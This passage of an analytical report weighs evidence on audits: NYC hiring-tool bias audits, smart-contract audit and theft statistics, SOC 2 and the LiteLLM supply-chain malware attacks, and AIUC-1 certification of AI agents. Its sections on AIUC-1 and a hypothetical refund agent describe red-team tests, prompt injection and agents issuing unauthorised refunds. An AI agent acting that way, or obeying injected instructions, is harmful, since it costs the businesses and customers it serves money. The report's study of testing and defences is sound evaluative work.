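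Some companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which a tool had failed.

### Why the audits do not show whether tools improved

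The annual audit requirement could, in principle, have produced the same kind of before-and-after evidence as the face-analysis tests. Gerchick and colleagues looked for this evidence but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, failed to renew the audit, or published a new one somewhere the researchers did not look.

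Even the 13 pairs are weak evidence of whether the tools improved. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use applicants from the same period as the 2023 report, so comparing the two could not show a change in the tool. Others used newer records, or a mixture of old and new. The reports also lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether the vendor had changed the software. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the tool might have become fairer, or different people might have applied.

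Raji and Buolamwini avoided much of this difficulty by using the same set of photographs for every product in both years. This let them list named competitors' scores side by side, so a journalist or customer could immediately see which was worst. New York's audits are scattered over employers' websites, use different data and often can't be compared. The law relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on employers with bad results, but it is poorly designed to produce that publicity.

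Buolamwini and Gebru's unofficial audit was easier in one respect, because they could choose a task whose results they could check by judging whether the software had labelled each face correctly. An auditor of a hiring tool can't make that kind of check for an applicant whom the employer never hired. The auditor also needs records that only the employer or vendor holds, and a law can help by requiring them to hand these over. Without some legal duty, outsiders could test only the hiring tools that anyone can use.

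### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined the public audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

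The figure of 17 counts issues rather than companies, and nobody has ruled on those issues, so it doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

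The difference between 1 and 17 is still striking, because both sides read the same documents. The city's staff had not used the department's formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The companies were also unusually compliant, because the city had taken them from lists of employers that had published audits. The exercise therefore did not cover employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

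For those employers, the city relied mostly on complaints. Applicants can complain only if they know that a tool rejected them and that the employer had a duty to audit it, and few could find this out. Those who did try to complain could easily fail to reach the department. The state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of them never got through to the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

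The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track annual audits and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding likely offenders when no one has complained, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the state had identified.

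Enforcement may have become stricter since. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The department also warned companies that autumn about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. WilmerHale's November 2026 account describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash under a different law but mentions no case under Local Law 144, though the department may have brought one that received less attention.

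Connecticut modeled its rules, which start in October 2027, on New York's law, but they require employers to give notice rather than commission audits (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination lawsuits. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring it, but it also lets them choose which tests to show the court.

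### Whether discrimination fell

Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design prevents researchers from knowing whether it reduces discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor. Better audits would help, but even a perfect measurement of a hiring tool would leave much about the law's effect unknown.

One reason a better audit result may not make hiring fairer is that people usually make the final choice. Suppose a shop's screening tool selects Black applicants at 0.75 times the rate of white applicants, and interviewers then hire from both groups at the same rate. Overall, Black applicants are hired at 0.75 times the rate of white applicants. The vendor then raises the tool's ratio to 0.95, but new interviewers hire the Black candidates they see at 0.75 times the rate of the white ones. The overall ratio falls to 0.95 times 0.75, or about 0.71, even though the audit shows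 a large improvement in the tool.

Selection rates can also differ without discrimination. If one group has more of the relevant experience, a fair tool may select more of its members. A tool can discriminate and still produce equal rates if it marks down the better-qualified group until the two rates match. A ratio below 0.8 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

The law may also change hiring in ways that an audit can't record. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Applicants may have benefited if the tools were biased. But the people who read applications instead may also be biased, and because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them, that bias would go unmeasured.

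Researchers could study discrimination more directly by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, but they would need many applications. Suppose that before the law, 10% of applications with white-sounding names and 8% of those with Black-sounding names led to an interview, and that the law halved the gap by raising the second figure to 9%. To detect that change under the same statistical conventions as in the calculation for audited agents, researchers would need about 26,000 applications with each type of name both before and after the law, or more than 100,000 in all. They would need even more to compare New York with a city that has no such law, and without that comparison they could not tell the law's effect from a general change in hiring.

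The first half of that evidence can no longer be collected, because the law took effect in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss the applicants the tools rejected.

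## Smart contracts: audited and unaudited code under attack

A smart contract is a program on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds money and pays it out according to the rules in its code. In a lending contract, for example, some people deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest, others borrow it against collateral, and the code sells the collateral if its value falls too far. A *protocol* is a platform that offers such a service and may consist of one contract or thousands. The industry is called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

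Thefts from smart contracts are easier to observe than discrimination by a hiring tool because they appear on a public ledger. Protocols often publish their audits to attract customers, so researchers can compare the records of audited and unaudited protocols. Thieves also have a strong incentive to look for faults. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) puts the average loss in a breach at more than $20 million.

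Most auditors work for a fixed fee before the protocol launches. They read the code, scan it with software that looks for known errors, and run it in a test environment. They also consider whether a user could profit by manipulating the rules, for instance by distorting the price at which the contract values collateral. The developers then fix the faults, and the auditor tests again before issuing the final report.

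Smart contracts are ordinary code, so they are only partly comparable to AI agents. A contract always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and an auditor can read every line and sometimes prove mathematically that a rule holds. Nobody can do this for the language model inside a refund agent. A contract's code also usually stays the same after launch, unless the developers built in a way to replace it. These differences make agents harder to audit, so weak results from smart contract audits would be a bad sign for agent audits. But a contract holding $100 million attracts more determined attackers than an online shop does. Contracts and agents have much the same surroundings, such as passwords, staff and web pages.

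### A fourfold difference

In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) matched 776 protocols on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains with a record of attacks up to 30 April 2022.

| | Protocols | Attacked at least once | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.49% |

One study concluded that an audit can reduce the average probability of an attack by a factor of four, but called this a rough approximation because it had matched only 56 attacked protocols.

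Selection bias is a more serious problem than the small sample. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 6.3 for the factor, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But experienced, well-funded teams may both write better code and buy more audits. Zhou and colleagues' wider collection of 181 incidents also includes thefts by operators who had built a backdoor into their own product, and someone planning that has good reason to avoid an audit.

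Selection would have to be strong to produce the whole difference. Suppose audits have no effect, and attackers succeed against 3% of protocols from careful teams and 20% of those from careless teams. To match the table, careful teams would have to run about 94% of audited protocols but only about 27% of unaudited ones. That gap is large, though not absurd in an industry that includes both well-funded companies and frauds.

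Zhou and colleagues also took audit status from databases they copied on 20 June 2022, after the attacks. A protocol that bought its first audit because of a theft would therefore count as an audited victim, making audits look worse than they are. Landsman and colleagues found that unaudited protocols did become more likely to hire a leading audit firm after a hack.

An error in the other direction arises because protocols that collapse after an early theft are never audited, while the survivors have time to buy an audit. Suppose 100 protocols launch without audits, thieves ruin 10 of them within months, and 60 of the 90 survivors later commission an audit. A table compiled afterwards would show no attacks on the 60 audited protocols and 10 attacks on the 40 unaudited ones, even though the audits prevented nothing. This error could be large, because nearly 80% of the hacks in Landsman and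 colleagues' data happened within six months of launch.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether, among protocols that had suffered an incident, the harm was smaller for those with an earlier audit or an emergency stop. They combined the two into one measure of preventive defence and found no strong evidence that these defences reduced harm ($p = 0.21$). This is consistent with the fourfold difference, because an audit could make a theft less likely without making a successful theft any smaller.

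### Adjusting for who buys an audit

Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch, and hackers breached about 4% within six months of launch. Recording audits at launch avoids the timing problem in the earlier study.

Before any correction for selection, they found more hacks among audited protocols, the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' result, probably because riskier protocols buy more audits. Protocols were more likely to have an audit if they relied on outside data such as market prices or ran on several blockchains, both of which give attackers more ways in. Protocols with larger deposits, which give attackers more to steal, were also more likely to have one. A tiny unaudited protocol may stay safe because nobody tries to attack it.

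The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They first matched audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar recorded features, and the difference in hacks was no longer statistically significant. They then used an August 2022 warning in which the FBI told investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. They expected the warning to put the most pressure on protocols whose customers vote on how to run them. If those protocols bought audits because of the warning rather than because of their own risk, comparing them with the others should reveal the effect of an audit. With this method, called an *instrumental variable* analysis, they also found no significant effect.

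These results are evidence against a fourfold reduction, but they don't prove that audits do nothing. Detecting a fall in the hack rate from 4% to 1% takes about 420 protocols in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for AI agents, and the full sample has around 1,900 audited and 2,200 unaudited protocols. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3.2% would take about 8,500 in each group, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The estimate based on the FBI warning is also imprecise, because the warning was only barely linked to audit purchases ($p = 0.047$). Matching can't account for features that nobody recorded, such as a team's private worries about its code. *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), a summary of the same project, calls the evidence descriptive.

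#### Leading auditors and bug bounties

Landsman and colleagues are more positive about audits by leading firms, which they define as the three with the largest recent market share. Market share is an imperfect measure of quality. When hackers breach a protocol, its auditor loses about 4 percentage points of market share within three months, but the researchers could no longer detect the loss after six months.

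The evidence that leading firms prevent more hacks is mixed. The researchers found no significant difference between leading and lesser firms after one correction for selection, but two other methods favoured the leading firms. One of these relies on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which teams with public code repositories hired leading firms less often. It assumes that ChatGPT did not affect those teams' hack rates in any other way, which is hard to accept because the researchers argue that such teams used AI to check their own code, and attackers could have used it to study the same code.

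The estimated benefit is also too large to be correct, though the direction of the effect may be right. In the paper's linear equation, the coefficient of −1.71 would mean that a leading auditor lowers the chance of a hack by 171 percentage points, when only 4% of protocols were hacked.

*Bug bounties* are standing offers to pay anyone who reports a fault, with more for serious ones. Unlike a typical audit, they continue to cover the system after launch. Landsman and colleagues found fewer hacks and smaller losses at protocols with a bounty programme, but teams that offer bounties may simply be more careful. The study's correction for this selection again depends on ChatGPT's release, so it has the same weakness.

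A live protocol also needs someone to react quickly to an attack. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 87 victims had an emergency stop, but only 51 used it within 48 hours, and one within the first hour.

### Why many victims had an audit

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, examined 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026 that totaled about $7.76 billion. In 105 of them (48%), the victim had undergone at least one public audit. This seems to count against audits and to conflict with the low attack rate that Zhou and colleagues found among audited protocols.

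The two findings are compatible. In Zhou and colleagues' own data, 23 of the 56 victims (41%) had an audit, even though attackers hit audited protocols about a quarter as often as unaudited ones. The share is high because 73% of all the protocols had audits. If both groups had faced the same risk, about 41 of the 56 victims would have had one.

In general, let $v$ be the share of victims with an audit and $a$ the share of all protocols with one. The attack rate among audited protocols, divided by the rate among unaudited ones, is

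$$R = \frac{v/(1-v)}{a/(1-a)}.$$

With $v = 0.41$ and $a = 0.73$, $R$ is about 0.26, which is the fourfold difference again.

Beyer's data show that 48% of victims had an audit ($v$), but not what share of all potential victims had one ($a$). If $a$ were 73%, thieves would have hit audited targets about a third as often as unaudited ones. If it were 46%, as in Landsman and colleagues' sample, they would have hit audited targets slightly more often. Neither figure is quite the right value for $a$, partly because Beyer includes cryptocurrency exchanges run by ordinary companies. The 48% therefore can't show whether audits work, and Beyer warns against reading it as a sign that they fail.

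The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. The share of victims with an audit fell from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. This could be because audits improved, fewer organisations bought them, or thieves turned to targets that seldom publish audits.

### Thefts outside the audit's scope

Beyer argues that audited organisations were still robbed because most of the thefts exploited something the auditor had not examined. A conventional audit covers the source code of one version, but not how staff store passwords, where the website runs or which outside software the team uses. He places nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited organisations outside normal audit scope.

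Beyer's own table supports eight at most. Four were thefts of private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments. In the other four, attackers deceived staff at the exchange Bybit, stole cloud credentials at Mixin Network, forged a proof at BNB Bridge, and borrowed enough votes to take control of Beanstalk. The only candidate for a ninth is the theft from Fei and Rari, but Beyer attributes it to *reentrancy*, a coding fault in which a contract pays out before updating its records, so a thief can withdraw the same money repeatedly. Auditors routinely look for this fault. Beanstalk is also debatable because an auditor who examined its voting rules might have foreseen the attack.

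Beyer offers several explanations for the remaining thefts. The code may have changed after the audit, the faulty part may have been outside the agreed scope, or the auditor may have missed a fault by not considering every path through the code.

The twelve largest thefts are also unrepresentative, because a typical theft is smaller and more likely to involve the code. Stolen keys, deceived people, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes account for about half of the money lost in Beyer's data but only 32% of the incidents.

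*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. The researchers found an earlier public audit for 68 of them. For all 68, whatever the victim's size, they read the audit reports to see whether the attack had gone through something the auditors had reviewed.

| Path of the attack | Incidents | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
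| Outside every audit scope found | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Inside at least one audit scope | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Unresolved | 2 | $5.1 million |

Attacks outside the audit's scope made up 68% of these incidents and 94.4% of the losses. Two thefts, from Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, account for most of the money lost, and without them the out-of-scope share of losses falls to 72.1%. For another 32 of the 135 incidents, the researchers could not establish whether the code had been audited.

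The 20 attacks on code inside an audit's scope are the clearest candidates for audit failure. Some of them are only probable matches, though, because the researchers could not always confirm which version of the code the auditor had reviewed. The closest relevant audit was typically 18 months old. It was less than six months old in three cases, and the researchers verified the reviewed version in two of these, Makina Finance and Ekubo Protocol.

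#### What the high share outside scope can prove

The figures are consistent with audits preventing many thefts within their scope, but also with audits preventing none. Suppose that without audits, 100 thefts would exploit the code and 50 would use stolen keys. If audits prevent 80 of the code thefts, 50 of the remaining 70 thefts (71%) are outside the audits' scope. The share would be the same if there were only 20 code thefts to begin with and audits prevented none of them.

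A comparison with unaudited victims would help separate these possibilities. If audits remove faults from code, thefts that exploit the code should make up a larger share of incidents at unaudited protocols than at audited ones. Neither paper reports this comparison. Gattermayer and colleagues state that they cannot measure how effective audits are, because their data include only victims and don't show how many protocols escaped.

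Both papers also come from people with a commercial interest in the answer. Beyer works for Oak Security, and two of the three researchers on the other paper work for ack3, which sells security reviews. Security firms look better if thefts happened outside the scope of audits, and ack3 also benefits because it sells scans that go beyond the agreed code. Its researchers disclose this interest. A single coder judged whether each incident fell within an audit's scope, so independent coders might classify some incidents differently.

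Unaudited protocols can also suffer attacks that fall outside the scope of a code audit. DL News reported a backtest by the company Exponential in which protocols without a published audit had a 68% greater chance of hacks and similar events. The article mentioned no adjustment for selection. One example was Ronin Bridge, which lost $624 million after launching without an audit. But Beyer attributes that theft to stolen keys, which gave the thief control of five of the nine accounts that approved transactions. Even a flawless code audit would not have protected those keys.

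### Keys, people and later versions

The Bybit theft in February 2025 shows how an attacker can get around audited code without breaking it. Several employees had to approve any change to the contract that held the exchange's reserves. Attackers disguised a change as something harmless, and the employees approved it. Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. According to Beyer, auditors had reviewed the contract but not the screen where the employees approved changes.

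The online shop could lose money in the same way. Suppose its refund agent needs a clerk's approval for any refund above $200, and an attacker alters the approval screen so that a $4,000 refund appears as $240. The agent and the payment limit both work as the auditor described, and the clerk follows the rules, but the attacker still gets the money. An auditor who relies on human approval as a safeguard has to test what the human sees.

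Suppliers create similar openings. Gattermayer and colleagues describe an attack on the betting platform Polymarket through another company's script on its website. At Resolv, which issues a digital currency, an attacker used stolen credentials to move from the company's code repository into its cloud systems and gain the ability to create new coins. In AI, attackers reached a certified company through its software supply chain. In each case, a review limited to the main product's code would not have revealed the problem.

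The project team is more clearly responsible for changes made after the audit. Gattermayer and colleagues count an attack as outside the audit's scope if it exploited code the team deployed after the audit, and they recommend a new review after any relevant change. They also want audit reports to identify the exact version of the code, its address on the blockchain, the accounts with special powers and everything the auditor left out. A customer or monitoring service can then compare the live contract with the version the auditor approved.

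The shop usually can't make this check on its refund agent, because no public ledger records which version is running. Unless the supplier discloses changes to the agent, or their contract requires it to, the shop could keep relying on an audit of version 3.1 long after the supplier has switched to version 3.2.

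## Security certificates and insurance for AI agents: SOC 2, LiteLLM and AIUC-1

A shop that can't inspect its refund agent can still ask the supplier for proof of good security. In the US, that proof is usually a SOC 2 report, often with an ISO 27001 certificate. Both predate AI agents. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, covers the agent itself, and the company behind it also sells insurance. Insurers are a promising source of evidence because they know how many customers they cover as well as how many make a claim, so they can calculate a claim rate. Public incident catalogues lack the total needed to calculate an incident rate.

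### What the two older documents examine

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The company being examined describes its *controls*, the routines and settings it relies on, such as two-factor login or a rule that a second engineer approves every code change. An accountancy firm then checks the controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to TechInformed's summary of the AICPA's description. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over an extended period, according to LLM Gateway, a company that has a Type 2 report.

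ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An independent auditor confirms that a company has a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing its security measures.

The refund agent's supplier could do well on both and still have a bad agent. Suppose the agent refunds $4,000 on a $40 order. The shop loses $3,960 even though the supplier's staff all used two-factor login, a second engineer approved the latest change, and the backups ran every night, as its controls required. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents are outside the scope of SOC 2, and that ISO 42001, a related standard for AI, certifies how a company manages its AI systems rather than how an agent behaves.

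The older documents, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, still matter to the shop because the supplier holds passwords and publishes software updates. A thief who steals the password to the payment system does not need to trick the agent, so it is fairer to judge these documents by whether they prevent such thefts. In March 2026, one happened at a company that advertised both.

### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway between programs and AI models. Developers write requests in one format, and LiteLLM passes them to any of more than 100 models and tracks the cost. Some developers have it without choosing it, because other software for building agents installs it automatically.

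On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, alerted a security mailing list the next day. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave the company's understanding of the cause. Together with a statement from the maker of the security scanner Trivy, which TechInformed reported, their account gives this sequence:

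1. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy to look for security flaws, but did not tie it to a fixed version.
2. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's release process ran one of these versions in an environment that also held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM.
4. The attackers took the passwords and published their own versions of LiteLLM.

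The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web domain that LiteLLM does not own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. The quick response was partly luck. A researcher at FutureSearch, which says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, said a bug in the malware caused a crash that revealed it.

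The number of victims is hard to estimate. A week later, PyPI's statistics showed almost 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day, or about 97,000 in an average 40 minutes. But one machine can download the same software many times, and many users had set their systems to keep using an older version. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software.

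The attackers got in through a security scanner, the kind of control auditors look for. LiteLLM could truthfully have told an auditor that it scanned its software for flaws.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, according to TechInformed. Delve was already in a public dispute unrelated to the malware.

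Several days before the attack, an anonymous writer who claims to work for a Delve customer accused the firm of fraud (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer alleges that Delve supplied ready-made records of board meetings and tests that never took place, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. Before the writer's employer had done any compliance work, Delve supposedly gave it a public page listing its security measures, including a penetration test it never had. The writer also admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them.

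Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. According to Inc., it describes its templates as starting points that customers must review and finalise. On 24 March, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve's founders on 3 April called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. The Tech calls this a removal, while one of the founders called it "parting ways". A search found no court ruling on the allegations.

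Even proof that Delve fabricated evidence for some customers would not show whether LiteLLM's auditor saw false evidence. If the evidence was false, LiteLLM never had a real audit, and the attack is not evidence about the value of real ones. If the evidence was sound, a company with a genuine SOC 2 report was keeping its publishing passwords where any tool in its release process could read them. The second possibility is more worrying for companies that rely on such reports.

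### Would a sound audit have prevented the attack?

An earlier audit could have found the weaknesses that let the malicious version of Trivy do damage, but not the malicious version itself, which had existed for only five days when the attackers struck LiteLLM. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack*, a security vendor's blog post, lists the relevant SOC 2 criteria. These criteria call for companies to assess risks from outside software, authorise and test updates to it, and watch their release systems for unusual behaviour.

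If LiteLLM is right about the cause, keeping the passwords away from the scanner would have stopped this attack. Restricting the scanner to one version might also have worked, depending on how LiteLLM identified that version. The attackers had redirected some of Trivy's version labels to malicious code, so requesting a version by its label could have delivered the wrong program. It is safer to identify software by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change, and LiteLLM began moving to this method after the attack. An auditor who recorded only that the scanner was restricted to one version would not have known whether that was enough to stop the attack.

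An ordinary audit could also have missed the problem. Auditors often check samples of records, such as picking 25 code changes and confirming that a second engineer approved each one. A scanner that updates itself creates no request for anyone to approve, so its updates would never appear in the sample. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to read the settings of the release process and check what each tool could access. A sound SOC 2 audit therefore had some chance of preventing the attack, but only if it included this kind of technical review, which a buyer can't assume.

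### A second attack after the repairs

LiteLLM's later record is more informative than the March attack, because after the attack the company had strong reasons to get a thorough examination. It hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate and Veria Labs to examine its software. It announced separate environments for scanning and publishing, passwords that expire quickly, and digital signatures for its releases. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek both credentials again, this time using a different compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors.

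The technical reviews found several flaws, which LiteLLM fixed within about ten days of the attack. One critical flaw let people bypass the login if a customer had switched on a particular option. A report through LiteLLM's new bug bounty then revealed another flaw, in the code that checks customers' keys. It was present in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.83.0, the release that contained the earlier repairs.

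LiteLLM later published a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, which an independent auditor had validated, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The order of posts on the company's blog suggests the report came out before the next attack.

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials. The company acknowledges that the security measures it added after the March attack did not prevent this. Those measures were better suited to the earlier attack, in which the attackers appear to have bypassed the official release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so a missing signature could have exposed them. A customer who checked version 1.107.0 would presumably have found a valid signature. The malicious version also reached LiteLLM's Docker images, which had been safe in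 March.

The dispute over Delve doesn't affect the newer report, so the October attack is better evidence that a company can have a current SOC 2 report and still send malware to its customers. The attack doesn't prove the report was wrong, because a Type 2 report describes a period that has already ended. One company's record also can't show how well SOC 2 works in general. LiteLLM is an unusually attractive target because its software has access to many other companies' passwords, and the repairs may have stopped attacks that nobody knows about.

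### AIUC-1: examining the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover what SOC 2 leaves out. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC attacks the agent in its own technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

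AIUC's submission gives the example of a refund agent. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The auditor looks for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, and that the system limits the size or number of transactions and logs every tool call. A separate test then checks whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

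This is much closer than a SOC 2 report to what the shop needs to know. A tester who tries to obtain a $4,000 refund on a $40 order will learn whether the payment limit works. But the certificate doesn't guarantee every safeguard the shop might expect. In AIUC's example, human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, which the supplier can choose to leave out. Two certified refund agents could therefore differ in whether a clerk must approve large refunds before they are paid.

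Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered, and warns that suppliers can meet some of the controls on safety and social harm with documents alone. Where the audit does involve testing, an agent that passes every simulation can still have rare failures, as the section on driverless cars explains.

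Quarterly tests make outdated findings less of a problem but don't eliminate them. If a supplier changes its agent at a random point in the quarter, the change will be in use for an average of about six weeks before the next test. A supplier that changes the agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or permissions change materially. This would be a better safeguard than a fixed schedule if suppliers reliably reported such changes.

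AIUC says in its submission that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety or relieve a bank of responsibility. It also discloses its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that reliance on a few testing companies can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests all miss the same kind of attack, every certified agent could have the same weakness.

### What an insurer gains from an honest test

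AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to test properly. If a certified agent leaks customer data and the policy covers the loss, a company that issued the certificate carelessly loses money. An ordinary auditor has no such stake in what happens after the report. Co-founder Rune Kvist says in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He compares safer agents to cars with airbags, whose owners pay less for insurance.

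Critics see a conflict of interest in the same arrangement. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were inflated. AIUC needs suppliers to want its certificate, and they are less likely to want it if they might fail the assessment.

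The balance of these incentives depends partly on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC could keep a customer worth $15,000 a year by overlooking a fault that adds a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. The fault's expected cost is $20,000, so AIUC would do better to insist on a repair if it bore the whole loss. If partner insurers bore 80% of the loss, AIUC's expected cost would be only $4,000, and it would earn more by overlooking the fault. Goldman reported that AIUC was working with insurance partners, which would have a strong reason to check AIUC's tests themselves if they bore most of the losses.

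An insurer that bears every claim still bears only part of the harm. If the theft of a customer database does $5 million of damage and the policy pays at most $1 million, the remaining $4 million falls on the shop and its customers. An insurer can also make money without preventing losses, as long as it can predict them. If it expects an agent to cost $50,000 a year in wrongful refunds, it can charge $60,000 and leave the agent as it is. Insurance reduces incidents only if the discount for a safer agent is large enough to pay for the repairs, or if the insurer refuses to cover agents that haven't had them.

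Claims records could eventually help settle the argument. Goldman was writing at AIUC's launch, before any certified agent could have built up a record, and Zeltser judges the certificate by its design. Comparing claims per agent between certified and uncertified agents would be more useful than either assessment. AIUC may not be able to do this alone, because Zeltser describes certification as what makes its insurance possible, which would leave it with few or no uncertified customers. It could still check whether the agents that did worst in its tests later cost it the most in claims. That would show whether the tests predict losses, but not whether certification reduces them.

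### What cyber insurers' records show

Ordinary cyber insurance is older and has produced some figures of this kind. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with claims records. It found that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack, through discussion exercises or simulated breaches, were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event than companies that didn't (Recamara, *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*).

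Rehearsals, like the tests in this report, are supposed to expose weaknesses before a real attacker does. They rarely keep an attacker out, but they may help staff contain a break-in before it becomes serious enough to count as a material event. In that case, part of the benefit is smaller losses rather than fewer attacks. Another explanation, from Marsh McLennan, is that planning for incidents also improves everyday security.

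The result is a correlation, and a little selection bias could produce it. Suppose rehearsals have no effect, careful companies have a 6% chance of a material event each year, and careless ones have a 10% chance. If 75% of the companies that rehearse are careful and 50% of the others are, 7% of the companies that rehearse will have an event each year, compared with 8% of the others. The first rate is 12.5% lower, almost the same as the published figure.

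Recamara mentions no adjustment for company size, industry or security budget. The companies also described their own security, and some may have exaggerated their rehearsals. The results could also understate the benefit of rehearsing, since companies that rehearse may be better at noticing break-ins and more likely to claim for them. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, so it has an interest in showing that such measures work.

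A randomised trial large enough to confirm the figure would be expensive. If 10% of the companies that don't rehearse have a material event in a year, a 13% reduction would lower the rate to 8.7%. By the formula used earlier for AI agents, detecting that difference would take about 7,900 companies in each group.

Three other measures were more strongly linked to fewer claims than rehearsals were: software that monitors laptops and other devices for signs of attack, logging and monitoring of activity, and security training for staff. Each 25% increase in the share of laptops and workstations with the device-monitoring software was associated with a 10% lower probability of a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant logins were 9% less likely to have a cyber event than those with weaker two-factor logins.

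The same selection problem affects all of these figures, so the ranking is only suggestive. If the ranking is right, a shop with a limited budget might gain more from continuously monitoring its refund agent than from another rehearsal or test.

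## Who chooses and pays the inspector: factory trials and AI auditors

Cyber insurers compare companies that chose their own security measures, so they can't easily separate the effect of a measure from the kind of company that adopts it. Two studies of industrial workplaces avoid much of this problem. In Gujarat, India, researchers randomly assigned some factories to a stricter kind of audit. In California, a regulator randomly picked workplaces for safety inspections. Both studies also measured the harm the checks were supposed to reduce.

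### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

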